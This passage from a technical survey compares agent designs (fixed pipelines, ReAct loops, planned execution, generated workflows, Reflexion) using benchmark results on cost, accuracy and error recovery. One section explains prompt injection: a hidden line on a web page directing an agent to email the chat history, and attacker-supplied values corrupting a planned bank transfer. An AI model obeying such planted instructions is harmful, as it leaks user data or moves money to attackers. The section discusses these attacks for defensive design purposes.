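Pipelines are also useful for training. A long agent run may have a hundred steps and a single reward at the end, so it is hard to tell which steps contributed to the reward. A pipeline divides the job into separate model calls that a program can score. Yang and colleagues at Moonshot AI used this to train Kimi-Dev, a model with 72 billion parameters. They started from an open model, trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes, and then applied reinforcement learning to the editing step alone. A patch earned a reward if it passed all the tests, and a generated test earned one if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

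In the pipeline, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per task, and 60.4% with 40 of each. After fine-tuning on 5,016 recorded runs of SWE-agent, it solved 48.6% as an agent in a single attempt. The pipeline-trained model needed about one forty-eighth as many fine-tuning tokens to match the best score that the base model reached after fine-tuning on the agent runs without the pipeline training.

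The agent also had more room to improve. It produced at least one correct patch for 74.0% of tasks in ten attempts each, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts per task to reach 73.8%. Yang and colleagues therefore regard the pipeline as a stage in building an agent rather than an alternative to one.

### Fixed stages in 2026

Research on software repair in 2026 mostly compares adaptive systems with one another. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), for example, has two baselines, mini-SWE-agent and live-SWE-agent, and both are agents rather than pipelines. Agentless remains a reference point, and Srinivasan and Menzies cite it as proof that a fixed pipeline can compete.

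Fixed stages are still used around adaptive loops. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a repair system that runs mini-SWE-agent's loop inside phases the developers configured. The model chooses its actions within a phase, but the system can leave the phase only by a route the developers wrote.

Some newer tasks don't provide the issue report that a pipeline like Agentless starts from. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives an agent a codebase with many bugs and no issue reports, and asks it to find and fix as many as it can. Agentless needs a report to write its first prompt, to compare with the code and to generate a test. Agents that choose their own steps also did poorly on this task. The best one fixed 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs, and most of the difficulty was in finding them.

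## Loops that choose each step from the last result

In a dynamic multi-step system, the developer writes only a loop around the tool-call cycle. The host sends the history to the model, runs any tools the response names, adds the results to the history and repeats. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or money.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop as a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. At step *t* the situation is the history *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation, each *a* is an action, and the user's question is the first observation. The policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability of the next action given that history. The model computes π, and the host produces the next observation. A static script without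 branches is the special case in which the action depends only on *t*.

Coding agents add rules for running tools. Anthropic's host can run several read-only tool calls from one response at the same time, but runs edits and shell commands one at a time so that they don't conflict. If the user's settings forbid a call, the host returns the refusal as the observation, and the model usually tries something else.

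### Recovering from a wrong page

Suppose the first search in the bridge example returns a page about a different Bridge A, in another city. A run might then look like this:

| Model call | Tool call in the response | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Bridge A replacement" | A list of pages |
| 2 | Page reader: the first page | Opened in 1932; still in use |
| 3 | Search: "Bridge A demolished, new bridge" | A different list of pages |
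| 4 | Page reader: the first page | Opened in 1911; Bridge B replaced it |
| 5 | Search: "Bridge B opening year" | A list of pages |
| 6 | Page reader: the first page | Opened in 1968 |
| 7 | Calculator: 1968 − 1911 | 57 |
| 8 | None; the response is the answer | |

The agent's code has no branch for handling wrong pages. When the model chooses its third action, its input contains the question, which mentions a replacement, and a page about a bridge still in use. A capable model will usually respond with a narrower query.

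The detour adds only two model calls, but with the earlier figures (1,000 tokens to start and 500 per step) total input rises from 13,500 tokens to 22,000, or 63%. The wrong page stays in the history, so every later call processes it again. The year 1932 also stays there, and the host would run 1968 − 1932 just as it runs the correct subtraction, so the recovery depends entirely on the model.

### ReAct

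ReAct, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", enlarges the agent's set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L* is a thought, such as "the paragraph does not tell x". It changes nothing outside the model, but it is added to the history and so affects later actions. Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B without further training and put a few handwritten example runs in the prompt.

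They tested question answering with HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The model could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. They deliberately made the search weak so that the model had to reason about what to retrieve. ALFWorld is a household text game where a task such as finding a paper and examining it under a lamp can take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent must buy one that meets every requirement in an instruction. The figures are success rates in percent.

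| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.4 | 71 | 40.0 |
| The same loop without thoughts | 25.7 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Chain-of-thought, no tools | 29.4 | – | – |
| Agent trained on expert or human runs | – | 37 | 29.1 |
| Human experts | – | – | 59.6 |

The ALFWorld figures are from the best of several trials. ReAct averaged 57% over six sets of prompt examples and scored 48% with the worst set, which was higher than the best trial without thoughts.

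The method in the second row is also a loop, so most of the gain in the two interactive tasks came from the thoughts. These results therefore don't show whether a loop beats a fixed pipeline, a question that later controlled comparisons examine. On HotpotQA, the loop did slightly worse than a single call with no tools. The best method there scored 35.1%. It ran ReAct and, if that gave no answer within seven steps, took the majority answer from 21 chain-of-thought samples.

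Yao and colleagues also read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs of each method on HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs that got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

### From prompted loops to trained ones

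The last experiment in the ReAct paper tested fine-tuning, an approach also used for later agents. When prompted with examples, the smaller PaLM models (8 and 62 billion parameters) did worse with ReAct than with the three other methods. After the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the 62-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter model.

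*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to software repair. SWE-agent's label varies between classifications, but its control flow is the same as ReAct's. At each step the model outputs a thought and one command, and the host runs the command and returns the result. The paper's main contribution is the interface, which has special commands to search a project (returning at most 50 results), view a file 100 lines at a time and replace a range of lines. After each edit, a linter checks the code for errors without running it. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as broken syntax, the host discards it and returns the error message. The host also collapses each observation older than the last five into a single line.

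With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench, against 3.8% for the best earlier retrieval pipeline. The team then changed one part of the interface at a time on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Version | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows whole files | 12.7% |
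| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary Linux shell only | 11.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |

The one-at-a-time search did worse than having no search command (15.7%), because the model tended to step through every result until it ran out of budget or context. Three points is only nine tasks, so the first two changes could be partly due to chance, but the larger drops are more convincing.

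Better models have since made much of this interface unnecessary. The same team's mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines of Python and one tool, the Linux command shell bash. It runs each command in a fresh process and only appends to the history. According to PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, it solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified with a strong model. The rise from 12.47% overstates the progress because the earlier score was on the full benchmark, which is a different set of tasks. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model in this same loop so that differences in score come from the models.

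The format of actions has also changed. In ReAct and early coding agents, the model wrote its action as ordinary text, which the host had to parse. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, found the first version of mini-SWE-agent still doing this. Providers now train models to produce structured tool calls. The coding agent Cline switched to these in October 2025, and Baumann (2025), in *Cline v3.35*, reports fewer errors and tool calls that can run in parallel.

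Training a model in the loop can raise scores without any change to the program. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared the open model Qwen3-32B with DeepSWE-preview, a version of it fine-tuned for coding agents. They ran both in R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE's developers had used for training. At the recommended sampling settings, the base model solved 23.9% of SWE-bench Verified and the fine-tuned one 34.4%. The advantage disappeared when they turned random sampling off (22.3% against 19.2%). The harness also affects scores. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, although both are loops of the same kind.

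### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently 95% of the time. The task then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product to estimate the success of a single pass through a chain of agents.

A loop can do better because the result of a failed step goes back to the model. Suppose the system detects 80% of failures and retries the failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

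0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and five steps succeed together with probability 0.988⁵ = 0.941, or about 94%. Over twenty steps the figures are 36% without retries and 79% with them.

The retry is probably less reliable than this assumes, because the cause of the first failure often remains. In SWE-agent's runs, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Using 57.2% instead of 95% for the retry lowers the five-step figure from 94% to 87%.

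The 80% detection rate is harder to defend. A syntax error or an empty search result is visible in the observation, but nothing marks a plausible page about the wrong bridge as wrong. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed SWE-agent runs by cause, it attributed 52.0% to patches that didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, and 23.4% to chains of failed edits. The linter helped with the failed edits but couldn't help with the incorrect or overly narrow patches.

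The calculation also omits an advantage of the loop over a script with retries. When a step keeps failing, the model can reach the answer another way.

### How input tokens grow

The formula from the bridge run also gives the total input tokens for longer tasks. A system that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 input tokens over ten steps, although the last call reads only 11,000.

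Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. In a loop that only appends to the history, the provider processes each token as new once and reads it from the cache after that. In the last column below, a cached token counts as a tenth of a new one, the price ratio that Li and colleagues use.

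| Steps | Input tokens | New tokens | Cost in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 11,000 | 16,400 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 21,000 | 41,900 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 51,000 | 178,400 |

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, explains that caching makes the cost of running the model grow linearly instead of quadratically with the length of the conversation. That is true of the new computation, but if cached tokens are charged for, the bill still has a quadratic part, a tenth of the size it would be without caching. At 50 steps, cached tokens make up 71% of the input bill in the table.

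Real coding agents look much like the bottom row, where 96% of input tokens are cached. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found the same share in a study of four coding agents on bugs that need edits in several places. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands agent and found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost even with caching. The tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round coding question and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code.

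Caching requires an exact match from the first token, so a small change can force the model to reprocess much of the prompt. In Codex, switching the model, tools or working directory partway through can invalidate the cache, and an early bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order had the same effect. Codex now reports many settings changes in a new message at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

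Cutting old material from an agent's history can cost more than it saves. SWE-agent collapses old observations, which changes the middle of the prompt, so a provider can't reuse its earlier processing of anything after the change. Trimming can also remove something the model needs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

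Caching doesn't make the context window larger. With the values above, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after 198 steps, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. Codex, like Claude Code, automatically replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter one. Because the shorter history may omit early instructions, Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the host resends with every request. A developer can also give a subtask to a separate agent, which keeps its own history and returns only its final response to the main agent.

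### Stopping rules

A loop needs a way to end, and most systems have several.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's response has no tool call | Codex, Claude Code |
| The model outputs a special finishing action | ReAct's "finish" |
| The run reaches a step limit | ReAct: seven steps on HotpotQA |
| The run reaches a spending limit | SWE-agent: $4 per task |
| The user or another program cancels the run | Strands Agents |

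The first two rules let the model decide when to stop, so a run can end normally because the model made no further requests, even if the task isn't done. The developer sets the limits. Strands Agents, a library for building agents, reports which rule ended a run, so a program can tell a finished answer from a run that hit its limit.

Anthropic's step limit counts the closing text-only response, so a task with three rounds of tool calls needs a limit of four. Spending can exceed its limit because the host receives the cost of a response only after the response arrives. When SWE-agent passed its limit, the host submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

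Some runs end too soon. In ComplexMCP, the benchmark of simulated office and shopping software, GPT-5.1 averaged 2.55 valid tool calls per task and solved 19% of the tasks, while three human volunteers made about ten and solved 94%. Li and colleagues found that the model often met a temporary tool error, said the task couldn't be completed, and ended the run. Another common mistake was skipping a check, for instance by paying for a shopping cart without looking at what was already in it.

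Other runs continue long after they have stopped making progress. SWE-agent's successful runs had a median of 12 steps and $1.21 in cost, while its unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. The model submitted 93.0% of the solved issues before reaching the cost limit, against 69.0% of all issues. Combined with the overall success rate, these figures imply that about 17% of the runs that ended within budget were correct, compared with only about 3% of those that the limit cut off. A higher limit would probably have helped few of the runs that were cut off. Similarly, fewer than 1% of ReAct's correct HotpotQA answers took all seven steps allowed.

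Bai and colleagues saw this pattern in newer models when they compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with the 100 that none did. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the unsolved tasks, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Costlier runs of the same task contained more repeated views and edits of the same file, and for the most expensive models about half of all file actions were repeats. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that a failed repair costs 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as a successful one, depending on the agent.

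A host can catch exact repetition by comparing each tool call with earlier ones. It is much harder to write a rule that separates needless rereading of a file from necessary rereading, for example after an edit. Asking the model to estimate its token use beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. When Bai and colleagues tested this, the models' predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low.

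### Different results from identical runs

The policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same history can lead to different actions, and the chosen action affects every later observation. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect in 60,000 task attempts, running SWE-bench Verified ten times for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same combination. Turning off random sampling didn't remove the variation, because the software and hardware that serve a model introduce small numerical differences. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different fixes.

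An average score also doesn't show how reliably an agent solves the same task. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would succeed on all five attempts only 0.5% of the time. So it solves some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Devstral-2 in the minimal harness was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five.

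The variation grows with the number of choices a task involves. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on tasks that use several applications and the least on simple operations in one. On one task, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but only one could repeat it.

Token use also varies. When the same model attempted the same task four times in Bai and colleagues' study, the largest run used on average about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and up to thirty times as many in extreme cases. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose slightly from the smallest run to the second smallest and then levelled off.

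This variation makes small improvements to a loop hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a gain of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect a gain of one point.

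## Plans written for one task and then executed

A dynamic one-shot system, such as the plan-writing version of the bridge system, sets its whole path before running any tool. The model doesn't reprocess a growing history before each action, as it does in a loop, but it also doesn't receive any results in time to change the plan.

### ReWOO

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, divided the work among three modules. The name stands for "reasoning without observation".

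1. The planner is a model that receives the question, the tool descriptions and a few example plans. It outputs a list of steps, each with a line of reasoning and a tool call. The label #E1 stands for the result of the first step, #E2 for the result of the second, and so on. Later calls can use these labels as arguments.
2. The workers are the tools. The host runs the calls and replaces each label with the real result once it has it. One of the tools can be a model, which helps when a step has to pick a fact out of a long page.
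3. The solver is a model that receives the question, the plan and all the results in one prompt, and writes the answer.

For the bridge question, the planner might write the middle column of this table:

| Label | Call in the plan | Result during the run |
|---|---|---|
| #E1 | Search: "Bridge A replacement" | A list of pages |
| #E2 | Page reader: the first page in #E1 | Opened in 1911; Bridge B replaced it |
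| #E3 | Model: name the bridge that replaced Bridge A, using #E2 | Bridge B |
| #E4 | Search: "#E3 opening year" | A list of pages |
| #E5 | Page reader: the first page in #E4 | Opened in 1968 |
| #E6 | Model: write the later opening year minus the earlier one, using #E2 and #E5 | 1968 − 1911 |
| #E7 | Calculator: #E6 | 57 |

The planner can write the second search without knowing Bridge B's name, because the label stands in for it. The run takes four model calls (the planner, two short extractions and the solver), while the loop took six. Assuming, as before, 1,000 tokens to start and 500 for each tool call and its result, the four calls use about 6,000 input tokens, compared with 13,500 for the loop.

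A plan with *k* tool calls needs about 2*p* + *kg* input tokens, plus whatever the extraction calls read, because the opening text is sent twice and each result once. The total therefore grows in proportion to the number of calls, not its square. The earlier example of a loop with 50 model calls reads 1,325,000 input tokens, 25 times the roughly 53,000 that an equivalent plan would read. Prompt caching reduces this advantage. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, the loop costs only about 3.4 times as much as the plan.

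Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both. The table also includes results for the better of two prompts that used no tools.

| Benchmark | No tools | ReAct | ReWOO | Tokens, ReAct | Tokens, ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6% | 40.8% | 42.4% | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.6% | 59.4% | 66.6% | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.4% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 1,874 | 1,089 |
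| StrategyQA (questions needing several facts) | 64.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 62.2% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 1,720 | 854 |

The token savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are less convincing. On HotpotQA, the gain is 16 questions in 1,000, which could be chance (the 4% gain in the paper's abstract is a relative figure). On PhysicsQuestions, it is one question out of 53. On three of the benchmarks, the model did better without any tools.

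Planning without seeing tool results didn't reduce accuracy. To find out why, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs each from ReAct and ReWOO. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. ReAct often repeated the same actions after a poor search result, and 18 of its runs overflowed the model's 4,096-token window, which no ReWOO run did. Current models have far larger windows, so ReAct would lose fewer runs that way today. ReWOO had more failures where the search found nothing relevant (29 against 20) and where the solver had the right evidence but gave the wrong answer (11 against 3).

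### When a result doesn't fit the plan

Like any one-shot plan, ReWOO's fails if the first search returns the wrong Bridge A. The model call at #E3 may then output "none" or an invented name, and the host searches for that. The solver may point out the problem in its answer, but it can't search again. Some ReWOO runs failed this way, for instance when the plan was to take a person's age from a Wikipedia page that didn't give it.

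Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell to 13.2%. They took this as a sign that ReWOO is relatively robust, but the same model scored 37.8% when asked the questions directly, so following a plan with empty results was much worse than answering without a plan.

Planning ahead is also impractical in unfamiliar surroundings. In one ALFWorld task, the agent must put a vase in a safe, and the room has 27 drawers, shelves and other places where the vase might be. A loop can stop looking when it finds the vase, whereas a planner would have to plan a search of every place in advance.

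### LLMCompiler and the longest chain

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) adds parallel execution to plans with placeholders. The planner writes a dependency graph in which each task lists the earlier tasks whose results it needs. A small program, the task fetching unit, starts each task as soon as those results are available. An executor runs all the ready tasks at the same time, and a final step combines the results into an answer. The first tasks can start while the planner is still writing the rest, which made one benchmark run up to 1.3 times faster.

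Suppose the user asks which of three bridges is the oldest. The three lookups take 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and comparing the dates takes 1 second. In sequence, the calls take 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 10 seconds. In parallel, the last lookup finishes after 4 seconds and the comparison after 5. In general, where *t*ᵢ is the time that call *i* takes,

sequential time = the sum of *t*ᵢ over all calls

parallel time = the largest sum of *t*ᵢ along any dependent chain

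In a dependent chain, each call needs the result of the one before. The rule assumes that the system can run any number of calls at once. Speeding up the 2-second lookup would not make the parallel version faster, because the longest chain goes through the 4-second lookup. The original bridge question is a single chain, so running calls in parallel would not speed it up.

Model calls also take time. A loop that requests one tool at a time would need five model calls for the three-bridge question. If each takes a second, the loop needs 15 seconds, while a planned run needs 7 (one for the planner, five for the tools and one for the answer).

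| Test | ReAct accuracy | LLMCompiler accuracy | ReAct time | LLMCompiler time | ReAct input tokens | LLMCompiler input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison questions | 62.5% | 62.0% | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| Movie recommendation | 72.5% | 77.1% | 20.5 s | 5.5 s | 20,000 | 2,800 |
| ParallelQA | 89.1% | 89.4% | 35.9 s | 16.7 s | 46,000 | 9,200 |
| WebShop, GPT-4 | 35.2% | 55.6% | 19.9 s | 26.7 s | – | – |

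Kim and colleagues ran the first two tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the third with GPT-4 Turbo. The HotpotQA questions all compare two named things, such as the nationalities of two film directors, so the lookups don't depend on each other. Movie recommendation needs eight independent lookups, but the speedup is 3.7 rather than 8 because planning and answering still take time. Kim and colleagues wrote the 113 ParallelQA questions, which combine lookups with arithmetic. On WebShop, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct but more successful. It opened all ten products in a list of search results before choosing, whereas ReAct tended to buy with incomplete information. Its higher success rate comes from looking at more products, which a loop could also do.

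A loop can get much of the speedup if the model requests several independent calls in one response. OpenAI had just introduced this feature, and a loop using it took 4.4, 7.4 and 19.3 seconds on the first three rows in the same tests. Each layer of dependent steps still needs a new model call, so the loop cost 2.5 times as much as LLMCompiler on ParallelQA. These figures are for 2023 models, and later comparisons test planned execution on newer ones.

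LLMCompiler can also replan. The host sends the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. In the bridge example, the new plan could start with a narrower search. Kim and colleagues used replanning for the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Which partial solutions to extend depends on a model's scores, so the planner plans one round at a time. Replanning makes the system multi-step, and if it replanned after every call, it would be a loop with an extra module.

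### Plans written as code

The plan in the table has no conditions in it. If the model writes the plan as a program, it can include if-statements and loops, which run without further model calls. Suppose the bridge system had a database of bridges instead of web pages:

```python
for bridge in find_bridges("Bridge A"):
    if bridge["replaced_by"]:
        successor = get_bridge(bridge["replaced_by"])
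        print(successor["opened"] - bridge["opened"])
        break
```

This script handles the wrong Bridge A because it skips any bridge that has no successor. The model wrote that condition before any result arrived. A condition can test a number, an empty field or an error message, but it can't easily test whether a page of prose is about the right bridge. The script would have to call a model to check that.

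Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, tested this approach under the name CodeAct. They wrote 82 tasks that typically need several tools and had 17 models attempt them with actions in Python, structured JSON or plain text. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With Python it also needed fewer steps, 5.5 on average against more than 7.5 with the other formats. Python had the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model still took several steps per task, so each script was a plan for only part of the task, and the model wrote the next one after seeing the output.

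Model providers now offer a similar feature called programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the model's context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that fetches all the expenses in parallel, adds them up and prints only the names of those who overspent. The script pauses at each tool call until the host returns the result, which goes to the script instead of the model. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

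The benefit of scripting tool calls depends on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports 38% fewer billed input tokens, with no change in accuracy, on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools. On τ²-bench, a customer service simulation that needs only one or two tool calls at a time, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Writing and running a script adds overhead, and the script can't skip a model call when the next step depends on how the model interprets the last result.

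A script also fails if the model guesses wrongly what a tool will return. *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains models to call tools from code, therefore instructs the model to print and inspect the first result before processing many items. According to *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), structured tool calls are easier to audit than scripts and handle malformed output better, but are awkward for complex combinations of tools.

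### What injected instructions can change

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the system will read, such as a web page. A loop is vulnerable because the model reads the page before it chooses the next action, so a hidden line such as "email the chat history to this address" can lead it to send that email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a plan limits this danger if the planner finishes before any untrusted text arrives and the host runs only the calls in the plan. A hidden line on the page about Bridge A then can't add an email step, but it can still corrupt the arguments of the planned calls, because the host copies values from the page into them. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that follows the user's intended steps but uses the attacker's account number. The attacker can do this by placing a false value in the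 right place, without any instruction. *AgentArmor* likewise argues that separating planning from execution protects the control flow but not the data dependencies. The protection also weakens if the system replans, since the planner then reads the untrusted results, and it doesn't cover malicious tool descriptions, which the planner reads before it writes the plan.

### Models trained to write a workflow for each question

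A developer can also train the planner. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 plans written by GPT-3.5 that had led to correct answers. As ReWOO's planner, the small model roughly matched GPT-3.5 on three benchmarks. The training data was simple to prepare because the plans contain no tool results.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ScoreFlow*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write a Python workflow for each problem. The workflow combines ready-made operators, such as one that writes code, one that reviews an answer and one that merges several answers. A different model, GPT-4o mini, carries out the steps. Training has three stages, which the team ran three times:

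1. The generator writes eight workflows for each training problem.
2. GPT-4o mini runs them, and each gets a score between 0 and 1.
3. The team pairs better workflows with worse ones for the same problem and fine-tunes the generator to make the better ones more likely.

Noisy scores can put a pair in the wrong order, so ScoreFlow samples each training pair with a weight equal to the cube of the difference between its scores. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has 64 times the weight of a pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. ScoreFlow averaged 85.3% on six benchmarks of question answering, coding and mathematics. AFlow, which searches for one workflow per type of task, averaged 80.6%, and a single call to GPT-4o mini averaged 76.0%.

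*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming problems. A small reasoning model was trained on about 1,400 examples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it mainly for how many tests the resulting code passed. With OpenAI's o1-mini carrying out the steps, the system scored 81.9% on three coding benchmarks, against 71.4% for o1-mini alone. Reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points, as the system scored 81.5% before that stage. Yue and colleagues class both ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner as generating the workflow before execution. However, FlowReasoner revises its workflow over ten rounds using feedback from test cases, so the final version isn't planned entirely in advance. The single call to o1-mini had no such feedback, so part of the gain may come from the tests rather than from fitting the workflow to the problem.

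Research from 2026 questions how much it helps to generate a new workflow for every question. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) took the five best workflows that AFlow found for each type of task and counted a question as covered if at least one of the five answered it correctly. Together, the five workflows covered more questions than ScoreFlow answered, and running the single best workflow five times covered about as many. This is an upper limit for reusable workflows, because a real system would have to pick the right answer out of five. *MoFlow* (2026) compared the two approaches using its own search method, and one search per benchmark matched or beat one search per question on nearly every measure across six benchmarks. The workflows it built for single questions also overfitted to the runs used in the search. On new runs of the same question, their combined score for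 quality and cost fell to as little as 28% of its original value, while the benchmark-level workflows kept at least 66%. *FlowBank* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches by using a pool of ready-made workflows for most questions and generating a new one only where it is worth the extra cost.

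## Repeated attempts with feedback

An agent that runs in a loop responds to a bad result by changing its next action, which an agent following a plan written in advance can't do. An agent can also finish an attempt, check whether it succeeded and, if it failed, start again from the beginning. Systems that do this differ mainly in what they keep from one attempt to the next.

### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, proposed carrying over written notes about earlier failures. Their system has an actor, which is a model that attempts the task (often in ReAct's loop); an evaluator, which scores the attempt; and a self-reflection model, which writes the notes. Trial *t* goes as follows:

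1. The actor attempts the task with any earlier notes in its prompt. This produces a trajectory τₜ, the record of its actions and observations.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score *r*ₜ, often just pass or fail. It can be a model, a program or a signal from the environment.
3. If the trajectory passes, or no trials are left, the run ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier notes, and writes a new note *sr*ₜ.
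5. The host adds the note to memory, which usually holds only the latest one to three. It then resets the environment and starts the next trial.

Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning because the notes replace the weight updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model's weights never change. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a version that allows two trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a note of at most five sentences, and the host adds it to the instructions for the second trial. If the note is empty, the second trial is an ordinary retry.

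On the bridge question, suppose again that the first search finds the wrong Bridge A, and that this time the model doesn't notice.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the prompt | None | The note from trial 1 |
| First page read | Opened in 1932; still in use | Opened in 1932; still in use |
| Next action | Search for the bridge that replaced Bridge A | Search for "Bridge A demolished" |
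| Later pages | Bridge B opened in 1968 | Bridge A opened in 1911; Bridge B opened in 1968 |
| Answer | 1968 − 1932 = 36 | 1968 − 1911 = 57 |
| Evaluator | Fail | Pass |
| New note | "The bridge that opened in 1932 is still in use, so it is the wrong one. Check that a page mentions the replacement before using its year." | None |

The evaluator reports only that 36 is wrong, so the self-reflection model has to infer why. It could just as easily attribute the error to the subtraction. In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, an agent had to name the best-known role of an actor who was in both a television film and the comedy 'Allo 'Allo!. It looked up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and gave the wrong answer. The note recommended looking up Gorden Kaye, but the second trial succeeded because the agent looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both.

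### Where Reflexion's feedback came from

The main 2023 results used a different source of feedback on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source of feedback | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 household tasks, GPT-3) | The environment's completion signal and a rule for spotting stuck runs | About 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (100 questions, GPT-4) | A comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
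| HumanEval (Python functions, GPT-4) | Tests that the model wrote itself | 80% | 91% |

ALFWorld signals only when a task is complete, so the rule ended a trial if the same action got the same response for more than three cycles or if the agent took more than 30 actions. Both systems ran for up to 12 trials. The baseline also reset and tried again, but without notes, and stopped improving after six or seven trials.

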